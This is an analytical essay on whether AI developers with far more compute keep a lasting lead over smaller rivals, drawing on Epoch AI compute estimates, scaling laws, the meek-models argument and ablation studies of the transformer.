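# Scale versus algorithmic lead: whether large AI developers gain a decisive advantage on known architectures

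## The question and the ideas it rests on

AI developers can get ahead of one another by using more computing power on their models or by finding methods that get more out of the same computing power. Suppose one developer has ten times as many chips as a competitor, but the competitor has better methods. Both build the same general kind of system using published techniques, and neither has an AI that redesigns itself. The question is whether the larger developer gains a permanent lead or the smaller one can keep up and perhaps overtake it.

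Several companies are in the smaller developer's position today. In the essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the AI industry, examines whether efficiency gains are large enough for such a company to compete with leaders that have ten times its computing power.

Comparing two models shows why the answer isn't obvious. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though it labels that estimate speculative. Training Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴, roughly an eleventh as many. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many standard tests into one number, GPT-5 scores 150.0 and Kimi K2.5 scores 148.4, and the error ranges overlap widely. Moonshot therefore came close to GPT-5 in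 under six months with much less computing power. But by then OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 Pro, which scores 154.7. Whether Moonshot was keeping up depends on how one defines that, and on where its efficiency came from.

### What developers spend computing power on

A modern AI model is a neural network, which uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters, to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training adjusts those numbers until the outputs improve. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer cuts text into short pieces, called tokens, and processes each one in the context of those before it. During training it can process a great many tokens at once, which suits chips that perform huge numbers of small calculations in parallel. This is a large part of why developers have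 been able to keep making these networks bigger.

Training usually has two stages. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token in a huge body of text, and after each batch of predictions the training software adjusts the parameters to make the correct tokens more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as math or programming problems, and the software adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to build o1, its first "reasoning model", which works through a problem at length before answering.

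After training, the developer runs the model for its users, which is called inference. Training and inference overlap somewhat, because training by reinforcement learning consists largely of running the model to produce attempts.

All of this takes compute, the computing power spent on building or running AI. It is commonly counted in money, in chips, or in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations, as in the figures for GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5. Because chips differ, analysts convert chip counts to a standard chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) uses Nvidia's widely used H100 and compares the peak number of low-precision operations each chip can perform. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. These are peak figures, and a badly run data centre will get less out of the same hardware.

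It also matters which compute one counts. The 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-5 cover only the training of that model. Before such a run, a developer also spends compute on experiments at various sizes, on generating training text with other models, and on models it never releases. Its research compute is the total of these and the final runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went to the final runs of models it released. Comparing two developers' final runs therefore leaves out most of what they spent on research compute.

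### Scale advantage and algorithmic lead

A scale advantage is a lead that comes from having more compute, data and money. An algorithmic lead comes from methods that get more capability out of the same compute. Researchers compare the two using effective compute, which is raw compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A larger developer with 10 units of compute and ordinary methods has the same effective compute as a smaller one with 1 unit and methods that are ten times as efficient.

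- Larger developer: 10 × 1 = 10 units of effective compute
- Smaller developer: 1 × 10 = 10 units of effective compute

In this calculation, a tenfold gain in efficiency has the same effect as a tenfold increase in chips. A method's compute-equivalent gain, here ten, is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for a given result.

If instead both developers start with ordinary methods, the score is 10 to 1. The smaller one then finds a way to triple its efficiency, which makes the score 10 to 3. When the larger developer learns the same method, the score becomes 30 to 3. Both now have better models than before, but the ratio is again 10 to 1. Epoch AI treats this as the deciding condition: a new method helps the smaller developer catch up only if it helps that developer more than the larger one. An impressive result from a small company shows that the company is efficient, but not that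 its rivals are less efficient or that they will still be less efficient in six months.

The multiplication is a simplification, because it assumes that a method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Epoch AI points out that some methods, including the transformer, save proportionally more as training compute grows. For such methods, scale and efficiency are not separate quantities that can simply be traded against each other, and a developer with many chips gains more from the same method than a developer with few.

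### Prosaic AI

How much one developer could know that the others don't depends on what kind of thing powerful AI turns out to be. In *Prosaic AI Alignment* (2016), Paul Christiano, who works on getting AI systems to do what people want (AI alignment), considered the case in which people build AI that can replicate human behaviour without any "qualitatively new ideas" about how intelligence works. He called such AI prosaic. At the time, he gave it a chance of more than 10 percent, partly because thirty years of experience had shown that learning algorithms with a lot of computation and data did surprisingly well against approaches that required an understanding of how to think.

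Christiano's concern was safety research. If the eventual system will resemble the ones people already know how to build, researchers can start on its alignment problems now and have little excuse for waiting. He didn't conclude which developer would win, but the premise also has a consequence for competition. He described prosaic AI as being at the point where one can write down some code and expect that it might work, given "enough computing power" and someone who "fiddled with the knobs a whole bunch". If that is right, no developer has a secret theory of intelligence that the others lack. Developers differ in how much compute, data and money they have, and in how well they engineer their systems, clean their data and choose their experiments.

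I think this premise favours the largest developer less than it first appears to, even though it makes resources more important relative to ideas.

 A public recipe also spares the smaller developer the cost of discovering it.

Christiano expected that developers would have to fill in many details of even a known recipe, including network design and optimisation. An algorithmic lead, as the term is used here, consists of such details. The set of known methods also grows. Large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning was new when OpenAI released o1 in 2024, and Epoch AI notes that several other developers followed within months, some with several times less training compute.

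The assumption of known architectures excludes a conceptual breakthrough that one developer keeps to itself. The question also sets aside self-improving design, in which AI improves its successors with little human help, so that each gain speeds up the next. If that happened, even a short lead might compound into a long one, and the sums above would be of little use in predicting the outcome. Leaving it out makes the question tractable, but may not stay harmless. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that the help developers got from their own models in research was perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years. The change would probably favour developers with more compute, since they can run more copies of their best models.

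### Being first, staying ahead and dictating terms

People who ask whether a developer will "win" may mean that it will be first to reach some capability, that it will stay ahead of its rivals for a long time, or that it will become strong enough to dictate to others, including governments. Evidence for one of these outcomes is often weak evidence for another.

OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, which led Epoch AI's capabilities index for a little over three months. GPT-4 had led for about a year from March 2023, longer than any model since. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

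A developer can stay ahead even if its best model is overtaken within weeks, because it can replace that model with its own. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro passed its GPT-5.4 Pro in April 2026, seven weeks after the older model's release, by 161.3 points to 157.9. The very largest developers can also trade places every few weeks while everyone else stays some distance behind. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scores 161.0, while GLM-5.2, which the much smaller Chinese developer Z.ai released a week later, scores 152.7.

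A developer would need far more than a high score to dictate terms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. GPT-4 was the top model for a year, but this did not give OpenAI such an advantage, and OpenAI could not stop Anthropic, Google and Meta from building competitors.

### Who has the compute

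Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the newest comparable estimates of the total compute used by each of the largest developers. The estimates are for the end of 2025 and combine research, training and inference.

| Developer | Median estimate, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
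| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

A developer with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at the same time. The five developers in the table are strikingly close, with no tenfold gap between any two of them. OpenAI has less than three times as much compute as SpaceXAI, and the intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could be the largest.

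The estimates cover the compute that developers use, which can differ greatly from the compute they own. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Google owns roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), but about half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and Google DeepMind shares the rest with services such as recommendation systems. The five developers together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Compute can also change hands quickly. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor SpaceXAI.

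Two developers with the same total compute may also have quite different amounts available for research and building their next models. Epoch AI infers from reported figures that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly equally between research and inference. Anthropic now devotes much more of its compute to research than to inference. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates from the filing that serving customers accounted for at most 27 percent of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026.

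The tenfold gap appears one tier down, between Anthropic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu). Both Chinese companies went public in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts, which Epoch AI compares with press reports of Anthropic's finances. Anthropic spent about $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, of which $4.1 billion went to research. MiniMax spent $180 million in the first three quarters of the year, and Z.ai spent $192 million in the first half. At a constant rate, their full-year spending would be about $240 million and $384 million, so Anthropic outspent the two combined by about 11 to one, MiniMax alone by about 28 to one, and Z.ai alone by about 18 to one.

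Those ratios are probably somewhat too high, because they assume a constant rate of spending and Z.ai's spending was rising steeply. Denain and Wu put its research compute for the twelve months to June 2025 at $216 million, of which $183 million fell in the last six months. The figures for Anthropic are also second-hand. Still, no plausible correction brings either Chinese company near parity, and describing them as medium-sized developers with a tenth of a leader's compute, if anything, overstates how much they have.

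Spending by the leading developers has grown a great deal since then. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Investors supply much of the money. According to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026), Anthropic raised $95 billion and OpenAI raised $122 billion in the first three quarters of the year.

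At this pace of growth, the gap in compute is also a lag in time. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. A developer with a tenth of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 had about as much as OpenAI had in the spring of 2024, so a tenfold gap was a lag of about twenty months.

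## How more computing power becomes more capability, and whether the gap lasts

A developer can be twenty months behind in compute but less far behind in what its models can do, because capability rises much more slowly than compute. Researchers understand this relationship best for pre-training, where they can train hundreds of small models, record how well each one predicts text, and fit a curve to the results.

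### The scaling law

The curve describes a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. At every point in a passage, the model assigns probabilities to the tokens that might come next. Its loss at that point is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the token that actually came next, so the loss is close to zero when the model confidently predicts the right token and large when it confidently predicts a wrong one. The model's overall loss is the average over a large body of text.

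Even a perfect model would have some loss, because text is partly unpredictable. After "my sister's name is", for example, it could only spread the probability sensibly over many names. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) splits the loss into an amount that depends only on the text and an amount that measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. More compute can shrink only the second amount, called the reducible loss.

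*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the law in its simplest form. Without the irreducible amount, it is:

L = A · C^(−α)

- L is the reducible loss.
- C is the compute used in training.
- A is a constant that sets the overall level of the loss.
- α is the scaling exponent, which determines how quickly the loss falls as compute grows.

Competition between developers with the same methods depends mainly on α. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, estimate that halving a model's error takes roughly 90 times the compute. That is enough to work out α, and from α the value of a tenfold advantage:

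- 90^(−α) = 1/2, so α = log 2 / log 90 ≈ 0.154
- 10^(−0.154) ≈ 0.70

A developer with ten times a competitor's compute therefore has about 30 percent less reducible loss. A hundredfold advantage cuts it roughly in half, and cutting it by 90 percent would take about three million times the competitor's compute.

The change in total loss is smaller still. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses a version of the law with 1.7 as the irreducible loss, 1,070 as A and 0.155 as α. This gives a total loss of about 1.90 at 10²⁴ operations and 1.84 at 10²⁵, a 3 percent reduction for ten times the compute.

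One way to interpret the 3 percent difference, suggested by Gundlach and colleagues, is to ask how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts better. The amount is inversely proportional to the difference in loss. For the two models above, their formula gives about 43 tokens at 95 percent confidence, or one or two sentences. A difference in loss that looks negligible can therefore be easy to detect, at least for an observer who can see both models' probabilities.

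### How well researchers know the exponent

The figure of 90 comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022). Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a developer has to divide its budget between a bigger model and more text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate. They then built Chinchilla, which used the same compute as the earlier model Gopher but had a quarter as many parameters and was trained on about four times as much text. Chinchilla performed better. The scaling law assumes that developers divide their compute well, and a developer that doesn't will get less than the law predicts.

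In their fit, loss falls with the number of parameters with an exponent of 0.339, and with the number of tokens with an exponent of 0.285. When a developer divides its compute optimally between the two, the exponent for compute is the product of these exponents divided by their sum, or about 0.155.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the original curve using 240 of its data points, recovered from a published figure. It found that the original fitting software had stopped too early, which one of the lead researchers on Chinchilla confirmed. The corrected exponents imply an α of about 0.178, so halving the reducible loss would take about 49 times the compute instead of 90. The correction makes little difference for a tenfold compute advantage, which would cut the reducible loss by 34 percent instead of 30.

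Other published exponents are much lower, but most of them describe total loss rather than reducible loss. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports, from a survey of the literature, that nearly all studies get an exponent of about 0.05 when they fit a curve to total loss without an irreducible amount. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that leaving out the irreducible amount changes the fitted exponent of one family of models by nearly a factor of two. An exponent of 0.05 for total loss is therefore no reason to think that reducible loss falls that slowly.

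Extrapolation is a bigger problem. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs, looked for curves that fit the data at least as well as the standard method's curve, and extended them to 300 times the largest training run in each set. The curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. Some of this spread arises because the standard method doesn't find the best fit, but on artificial data, even curves within 1 percent of the best fit differed by a factor of about 75.

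The advice about dividing compute has held up better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms it after changing the original analysis in several ways. The law is thus a decent guide to how much a model gains from ten times the compute near the scales researchers have tested, but a poor guide to the value of a lead that takes one developer hundreds of times beyond them.

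### The meek-models argument

Because compute has diminishing returns, a developer may outspend its competitors by a growing margin and still see its advantage shrink. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson of MIT made this argument in 2025. They call a model "meek" if its developer has a limited budget.

In the paper's example, two developers each start with $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ operations. One multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year, while the other keeps spending $1,000. Both benefit from cheaper chips and better algorithms, so even the developer with the fixed budget gets more effective compute each year. Hardware contributes a factor of 1.4 a year and algorithms a factor of 2.8, which together nearly quadruple the effective compute that $1,000 buys.

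The gap is the difference between the two reducible losses after t years:

gap = A · [(g_a · g_h)^t · C₀]^(−α) − A · [(g_a · g_h · g_i)^t · C₀]^(−α)

Here g_a is the yearly factor for algorithms, g_h the factor for hardware, g_i the factor for the extra investment that only one developer makes, and C₀ the compute with which both start. Round numbers make the result easier to follow. Let algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year, hardware by 1.4 and investment by 3, and set A and C₀ to 1. Effective compute then grows 4.2-fold a year for the developer with the fixed budget and 12.6-fold for the other:

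gap = 4.2^(−0.154t) − 12.6^(−0.154t)

| Years | Ratio of spending | Reducible loss, fixed budget | Reducible loss, growing budget | Gap | Ratio of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| 3.4 | 40 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 243 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 5.4 |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 0.012 | 0.0004 | 0.012 | 29 |

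At first the bigger spender improves faster and pulls ahead. After about 3.4 years it has removed nearly three quarters of its reducible loss and has little left to gain. The developer with the fixed budget still has plenty to gain, and it keeps improving because both developers benefit from progress in chips and algorithms. The gap shrinks from then on, even though the bigger spender is soon spending thousands of times as much.

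The peak comes at ln(ln 12.6 / ln 4.2) / (0.154 × ln 3) years. With the paper's own factors, the same formula gives about 3.3 years. *The rise of smaller 'meek models' could democratize AI systems*, Murray's account of the research for MIT's business school, reports a peak after roughly five years, which doesn't match the formula. Murray also quotes Lynch as saying that one can think of scale as "a short-term strategy". The timing of the peak depends heavily on α, the exponent with which reducible loss falls. If α were only 0.057, as in older estimates, the peak would come after nine or ten years.

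Years are counted from when the fixed budget is still large enough to build a leading model. For a budget of $1,000, Gundlach and colleagues put that date at 2017. For a company that matched the leaders in 2026 and then froze its spending, year zero would be 2026. On these numbers, its gap with the leaders would grow until around 2029 or 2030 before it began to shrink.

A medium-sized developer is usually in a different position, because its budget grows too. If it always has a tenth of the leader's compute and uses the same methods, the scaling law implies that the gap in loss is always 30 percent of the smaller developer's reducible loss. As that loss falls, the gap shrinks with it from the start. The smaller developer is therefore catching up as measured by the difference between the two reducible losses, but not by their ratio, because the leader's reducible loss stays 30 percent lower.

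### Meek and mighty metrics

The last column of the table has the same ambiguity. After year 3.4, the gap between the two losses shrinks, but their ratio keeps rising. Fogelson and colleagues, who include all three researchers behind the original argument, revised it in 2026 to address this problem. They argue that convergence depends on how people measure capability, and that two reasonable measures of the same ability can give opposite answers.

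They illustrate this with two software engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the code every few hours and wants as much of it as possible to be correct. The share of correct code can't exceed 100 percent, so as models improve she will notice less and less difference between an expensive one and a cheap one. Her colleague wants to hand over the longest task he can at a tolerable risk of failure. Task length has no upper limit, so he will keep finding that the model with more compute can do more.

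Fogelson and colleagues turn this into a definition. A metric, in their sense, is a function P(C) that gives a model's performance for each amount of effective training compute. It has to be smooth, and it can't fall as compute rises, since a developer can always discard a bigger model that turned out worse. Suppose that one developer's compute grows by a factor of b each year and another's by a smaller factor a, with both factors above 1. The metric is meek if, for every such pair and every starting compute C₀,

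P(b^t · C₀) − P(a^t · C₀) → 0 as t → ∞

Otherwise it is mighty. The gap on a mighty metric may widen forever, but it may also settle at a constant size.

Their simplest theorem is that every metric with an upper limit is meek. Both developers' compute grows without end, so both approach the same limit and the difference between them approaches zero. This covers test scores, which stop at 100 percent, and loss, which cannot fall below an irreducible amount. The 2025 result follows as a special case.

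Metrics without an upper limit are harder to classify. The boundary turns out to be log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Provided that an unbounded metric grows in a reasonably regular way, it is meek only if it grows more slowly than that. Three examples with the growth factors from the table show why:

- If P = log C, the gap widens by log 3, or about 1.1, every year.
- If P = log log C, the gap approaches log(log 12.6 / log 4.2), or about 0.57, and stays there.
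- If P is the square root of log log C, the gap shrinks towards zero.

Log log C grows very slowly. It rises by 0.69 each time compute is squared, so going from 10²⁵ to 10⁵⁰ operations adds only as much as going from a few trillion to 10²⁵. The familiar unbounded measures of what training achieves all rise faster than this, so in practice it is usually enough to ask whether the measure has a ceiling.

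### Why error rates converge and task length does not

The two engineers' measures are closely related. If a task has n steps and the model makes an error on each step with a small probability ε, it completes the task with probability (1 − ε)^n. The longest task it completes half the time therefore has about 0.69/ε steps, so halving the error rate doubles that length.

Suppose a medium-sized developer's model fails on 1 percent of steps. If error rates fall in line with reducible loss, a developer with ten times the compute has a model that fails on 0.7 percent. The smaller developer's model has a 50 percent chance of completing a task of 69 steps, and the larger developer's has the same chance on a task of 98. Some years later, both have reduced their error rates tenfold. The models now fail on 0.1 and 0.07 percent of steps, a difference that few people checking single steps would notice.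 But at the same odds they can complete tasks of 693 and 988 steps, so the gap in task length has grown from 29 steps to 295.

In this example the larger developer's tasks are always 1.4 times as long. If its compute advantage were growing, as in the original meek-models argument, the ratio would also grow.

Measurements suggest that 1.4 may be too low. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Fogelson and colleagues use METR's older estimate that this length doubles every seven months, and assume that the leaders' effective compute grows about elevenfold a year. If the growth in compute explained all the growth in task length, ten times the compute would mean tasks about three times as long. This estimate is rough, because reinforcement learning and better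 software around the models have probably contributed too. The step-by-step model is also crude, because it assumes that errors are independent and that one error ruins the task, although a coding system can often notice and fix a mistake.

Fogelson and colleagues apply METR's trend to a leader whose spending keeps growing and to a developer whose budget stays fixed from the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. On their assumptions, the developer with the fixed budget moves along the same path at 55 percent of the speed. Their formulas and constants give these results:

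| Measure | Date | Growing budget | Fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of completing a one-hour task | March 2027 | 89% | 56% |
| Chance of completing a one-hour task | March 2033 | over 99.9% | 97% |
| Length of task completed half the time | March 2027 | 11 hours | 1.3 hours |
| Length of task completed half the time | March 2033 | about 14,000 hours | 67 hours |

By 2033 the two models would be almost interchangeable for someone delegating an hour of work, but only one would be of any use for a project of several years. Fogelson and colleagues describe their estimates as stylised, not as forecasts, and METR has since measured faster growth. The dates therefore shouldn't be taken literally, but the contrast between the rows doesn't depend on them.

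Test scores hide a similar difference. Going from 90 to 99 percent and going from 99 to 99.9 percent each cut errors tenfold, so the two gains are equal if what matters is the number of nines, but the second looks trivial on a test that ends at 100 percent. Fogelson and colleagues derive that the number of nines rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, which makes it a mighty metric. The fourth nine would probably matter to the operator of a nuclear plant but might not matter to an accountant.

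Chess has both kinds of measure, strength and the chance of winning. In a common model of games without draws, a player's chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. An engine 100 times as strong as a human wins about 99 percent of their games, and one 1,000 times as strong wins 99.9 percent. Any further increase in strength can add at most 0.1 percentage points. Any cheap smartphone can now beat a world champion, so an expensive engine no longer has an advantage for someone who only wants to beat humans.

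The stronger chess engine keeps its advantage over the weaker one. If it is ten times as strong, it wins 91 percent of their games, and it would still do so if both became a million times stronger. Whether chess is a case of convergence therefore depends on the opponent, and AI developers and their customers often compete with one another.

The same choice arises with harmful uses. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a model that can guide a novice through key steps in making a biological weapon. Most of the danger may come from crossing that threshold. If so, a developer with a fixed budget will eventually create much the same danger as the leader does today. But there is no obvious limit to how many targets someone can attack, or how quickly.

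### Where the argument is weak

Recent evidence on whether models are converging is mixed. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) studied LM Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's rating advantage fell by 53 percent over the tenth-ranked model, 61 percent over the twentieth and 66 percent over the fiftieth. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold. On a standard rating scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64 percent of comparisons.

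These developers did not hold their budgets fixed, so the results don't test the meek-models argument directly, and Raman and colleagues make no claim about the cause. Voters can also reward only differences they notice, and somebody who asks for a birthday poem may be unable to tell the best model from the tenth-best. The ratings are decent evidence that models have become more alike for ordinary conversation, but much weaker evidence about week-long programming projects.

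Gundlach and colleagues found that, on a standard knowledge test, the best model priced between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens had been closing in on the best model overall. But when they used the number of parameters as a stand-in for training compute, the data were inconclusive, and the gap seemed to be constant or widening. Price isn't a good measure of training spending, because a low price may reflect a developer's skill at making models cheap to run.

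Even where convergence occurs, it can take a long time. In the example with round numbers, the gap in loss doesn't fall to a tenth of its peak until about year 17. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the leader's advantage lasts longer on tasks that require several correct answers in a row. The leader can therefore be well ahead for decades even if a theorem shows that the gap closes as time goes to infinity. For a company that has to raise money next year, or a government worried about a rival, the size of the gap at its peak may matter more than what happens afterwards.

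In some competitions, any lead is enough to win. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a government contract that goes entirely to the best-performing model. They concede that their framework can't represent such cases, because the reward depends on both developers' capabilities, while a metric, as they define it, depends on only one. If the best model succeeds 99.9 percent of the time and the next best 99.8 percent, they have converged by any ordinary standard, but the second company still loses the contract. In practice, luck usually plays some part, so a tiny lead only slightly improves the chance of winning.

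Another weakness is that the original argument is about predicting human text. Gundlach and colleagues explain convergence partly by saying that this task requires a limited number of abilities, and that bigger models master ever narrower ones. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data change what models learn, and may take them beyond human abilities. The researchers said in 2025 that they were uncertain whether their argument would apply to such training. This is a serious gap, because every leading developer now trains its models partly with reinforcement learning. The theorem about bounded metrics would still hold, since it doesn't depend on the kind of training, but the value of α and the dates that follow from it might not.

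The 2026 argument also depends on the leader continuing to raise its spending exponentially, which requires revenue or investors who expect it. If the leader's spending levels off, its advantage in compute stops growing and the smaller developer can keep up more easily. Gundlach and colleagues found that halting this growth after five years would make little difference to the gap in loss, because extra compute would by then reduce loss very little, but a large difference to the gap in task length, which would otherwise keep widening.

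### Compute for running models

Developers also differ in how much compute they can use to run their models, which adds a second gap to the one from training. A reasoning model can do better on a hard problem if it works for longer, or if it makes many attempts and there is a way to check which is right.

This advantage is also limited on any single task. The share of problems solved rises towards 100 percent with repeated attempts, so it is a meek metric even if one developer can make a million times as many attempts as another. Fogelson and colleagues also cite evidence that extra compute at inference brings sharply diminishing returns on METR's measure of task length, which has no ceiling in principle.

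Gundlach and colleagues argue that people who only want to use AI will catch up with the leaders much faster than those who want to train it. Their example is a user who can spend one cent per million tokens. On the slowest trend they considered, the cost of running a model of a given quality falls ninefold a year, so each year this user can run a model that is effectively nine times as large. Training that larger model well would take a developer about 81 times the compute, because the number of training tokens has to grow along with the model. The user therefore gets access to much better models each year, until they can afford the best one available. But a developer still has to train that model and be willing to offer it, and the user's gain doesn't make a medium-sized developer any more competitive.

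The gaps in training and inference compute may also reinforce each other. Gundlach and colleagues adopt the hypothesis that inference compute multiplies training compute, so doubling one makes up for halving the other. A developer with ten times as much of both would then have the equivalent of a hundredfold advantage in training compute, which would cut its reducible loss by about half instead of 30 percent. Nobody has established a scaling law that covers both kinds of compute, and Fogelson and colleagues leave that for later work.

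They also leave open what happens when a developer uses its extra compute to do more tasks instead of doing each task better. A company that can run ten million copies of a model can get more work done than a company that can run one million, even if the models are identical, and the amount of work has no ceiling. For a developer that sells AI labour or uses it for research, this may be the most durable advantage of scale, and a convergence in test scores wouldn't reduce it.

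### If algorithmic progress is not shared

The whole meek-models argument so far depends on the developer with the fixed budget getting better algorithms at the same rate as the leader. Because that developer's spending doesn't grow, it can improve only through shared progress. If the leader can keep its methods secret, the developer with the fixed budget can improve only through cheaper chips.

Using the same round numbers, suppose that algorithms improve threefold a year for the leader and not at all for its smaller competitor. The leader's effective compute still grows 12.6-fold a year, but the competitor's grows only 1.4-fold. The gap in reducible loss then peaks at 0.64 after about six years, compared with 0.21 after 3.4 years when algorithmic progress is shared. The gap still shrinks eventually, because better hardware alone moves the competitor towards the same limit, but it shrinks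 much more slowly. After ten years it is about 0.58, more than six times as large as with shared progress, and after twenty years it is about 0.35, roughly thirty times as large.

Complete secrecy and complete sharing are both extreme assumptions. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) report in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* that developers differ by up to a factor of 61 in the compute they need for a given capability. Even a shared method may not help everyone equally, because the gains from some methods grow with compute. Fogelson and colleagues treat such methods as an increase in the leader's rate of investment. This leaves their long-run classification of metrics unchanged but makes the gap larger in the meantime.

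## How better algorithms stand in for computing power

How far better algorithms can make up for a shortage of chips depends on how fast they improve and whether they save the same proportion of compute at every scale. Estimates of the rate of improvement have usually assumed that they do, but there is now evidence against this assumption for the transformer, probably the most important method of the past decade.

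### Savings that depend on scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute instead of a single number. It defines the gain f(C) of a new method B over an old method A so that a model trained with A on C operations performs as well as a model trained with B on C / f(C) operations.

The table applies the definition to two hypothetical methods. The first cuts the required compute fourfold at every scale, while the second has a gain that doubles with each tenfold increase in compute.

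| Compute with the old method | Constant gain | Compute then needed | Growing gain | Compute then needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 4 | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ | 1 | 10²⁰ |
| 10²² | 4 | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 4 | 2.5 × 10²¹ |
| 10²⁴ | 4 | 2.5 × 10²³ | 16 | 6.3 × 10²² |
| 10²⁶ | 4 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 64 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |

A researcher who tried both methods at 10²⁰ operations would discard the method whose gain grows with scale, because it saves nothing there. At 10²² operations the two look equally good, and at 10²⁶ the same method needs only a sixteenth as much compute as the other. A figure for a method's gain therefore means little without the scale at which it was measured.

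### Taking a transformer apart

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance in pre-training fell about threefold a year. It used a scaling law for loss in which each parameter and each token of training text counts for more with every calendar year. Progress in such a model depends only on the date, so a developer with a thousand dollars benefits in the same proportion as one with a billion. The estimated total gain from 2012 to 2023 was about 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues began their experiments to find out which inventions could add up to so much.

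They looked for the answer with ablations, experiments in which researchers change one part of a system and measure how much worse it gets. Their baseline was a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. For each change, they measured how much compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. These were the main gains:

- Moving the normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range, from after each block of calculations to before it: 1.87 times.
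- Using AdamW, a more elaborate rule for adjusting the parameters, instead of plain gradient descent: 1.67 times.
- Using a newer way of telling the model the order of the tokens: 1.44 times.
- Using a newer version of the simple function that the network applies to its intermediate results: 1.17 times.

Different schedules for changing the size of the adjustments during training made a difference of less than 5 percent.

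The gains were also smaller in combination. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four parts of the transformer to roughly their 2017 versions, the separate measurements predicted a total difference of 3.55 times, but the actual difference was 1.33 times. They then compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the type of network that many language models used before the transformer, which reads text one token at a time. Based on the product of all the separate gains, the transformer should have needed 21.7 times less compute, but it needed only 7.9 times less.

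One explanation is that the parts of a network are suited to one another. A modern car with a Model T engine might run worse than the Model T did, so a test that swapped only the engines would give the modern engine too much credit for a century of progress. For a smaller developer, this means that combining published improvements saves less computing power than multiplying their advertised savings would suggest.

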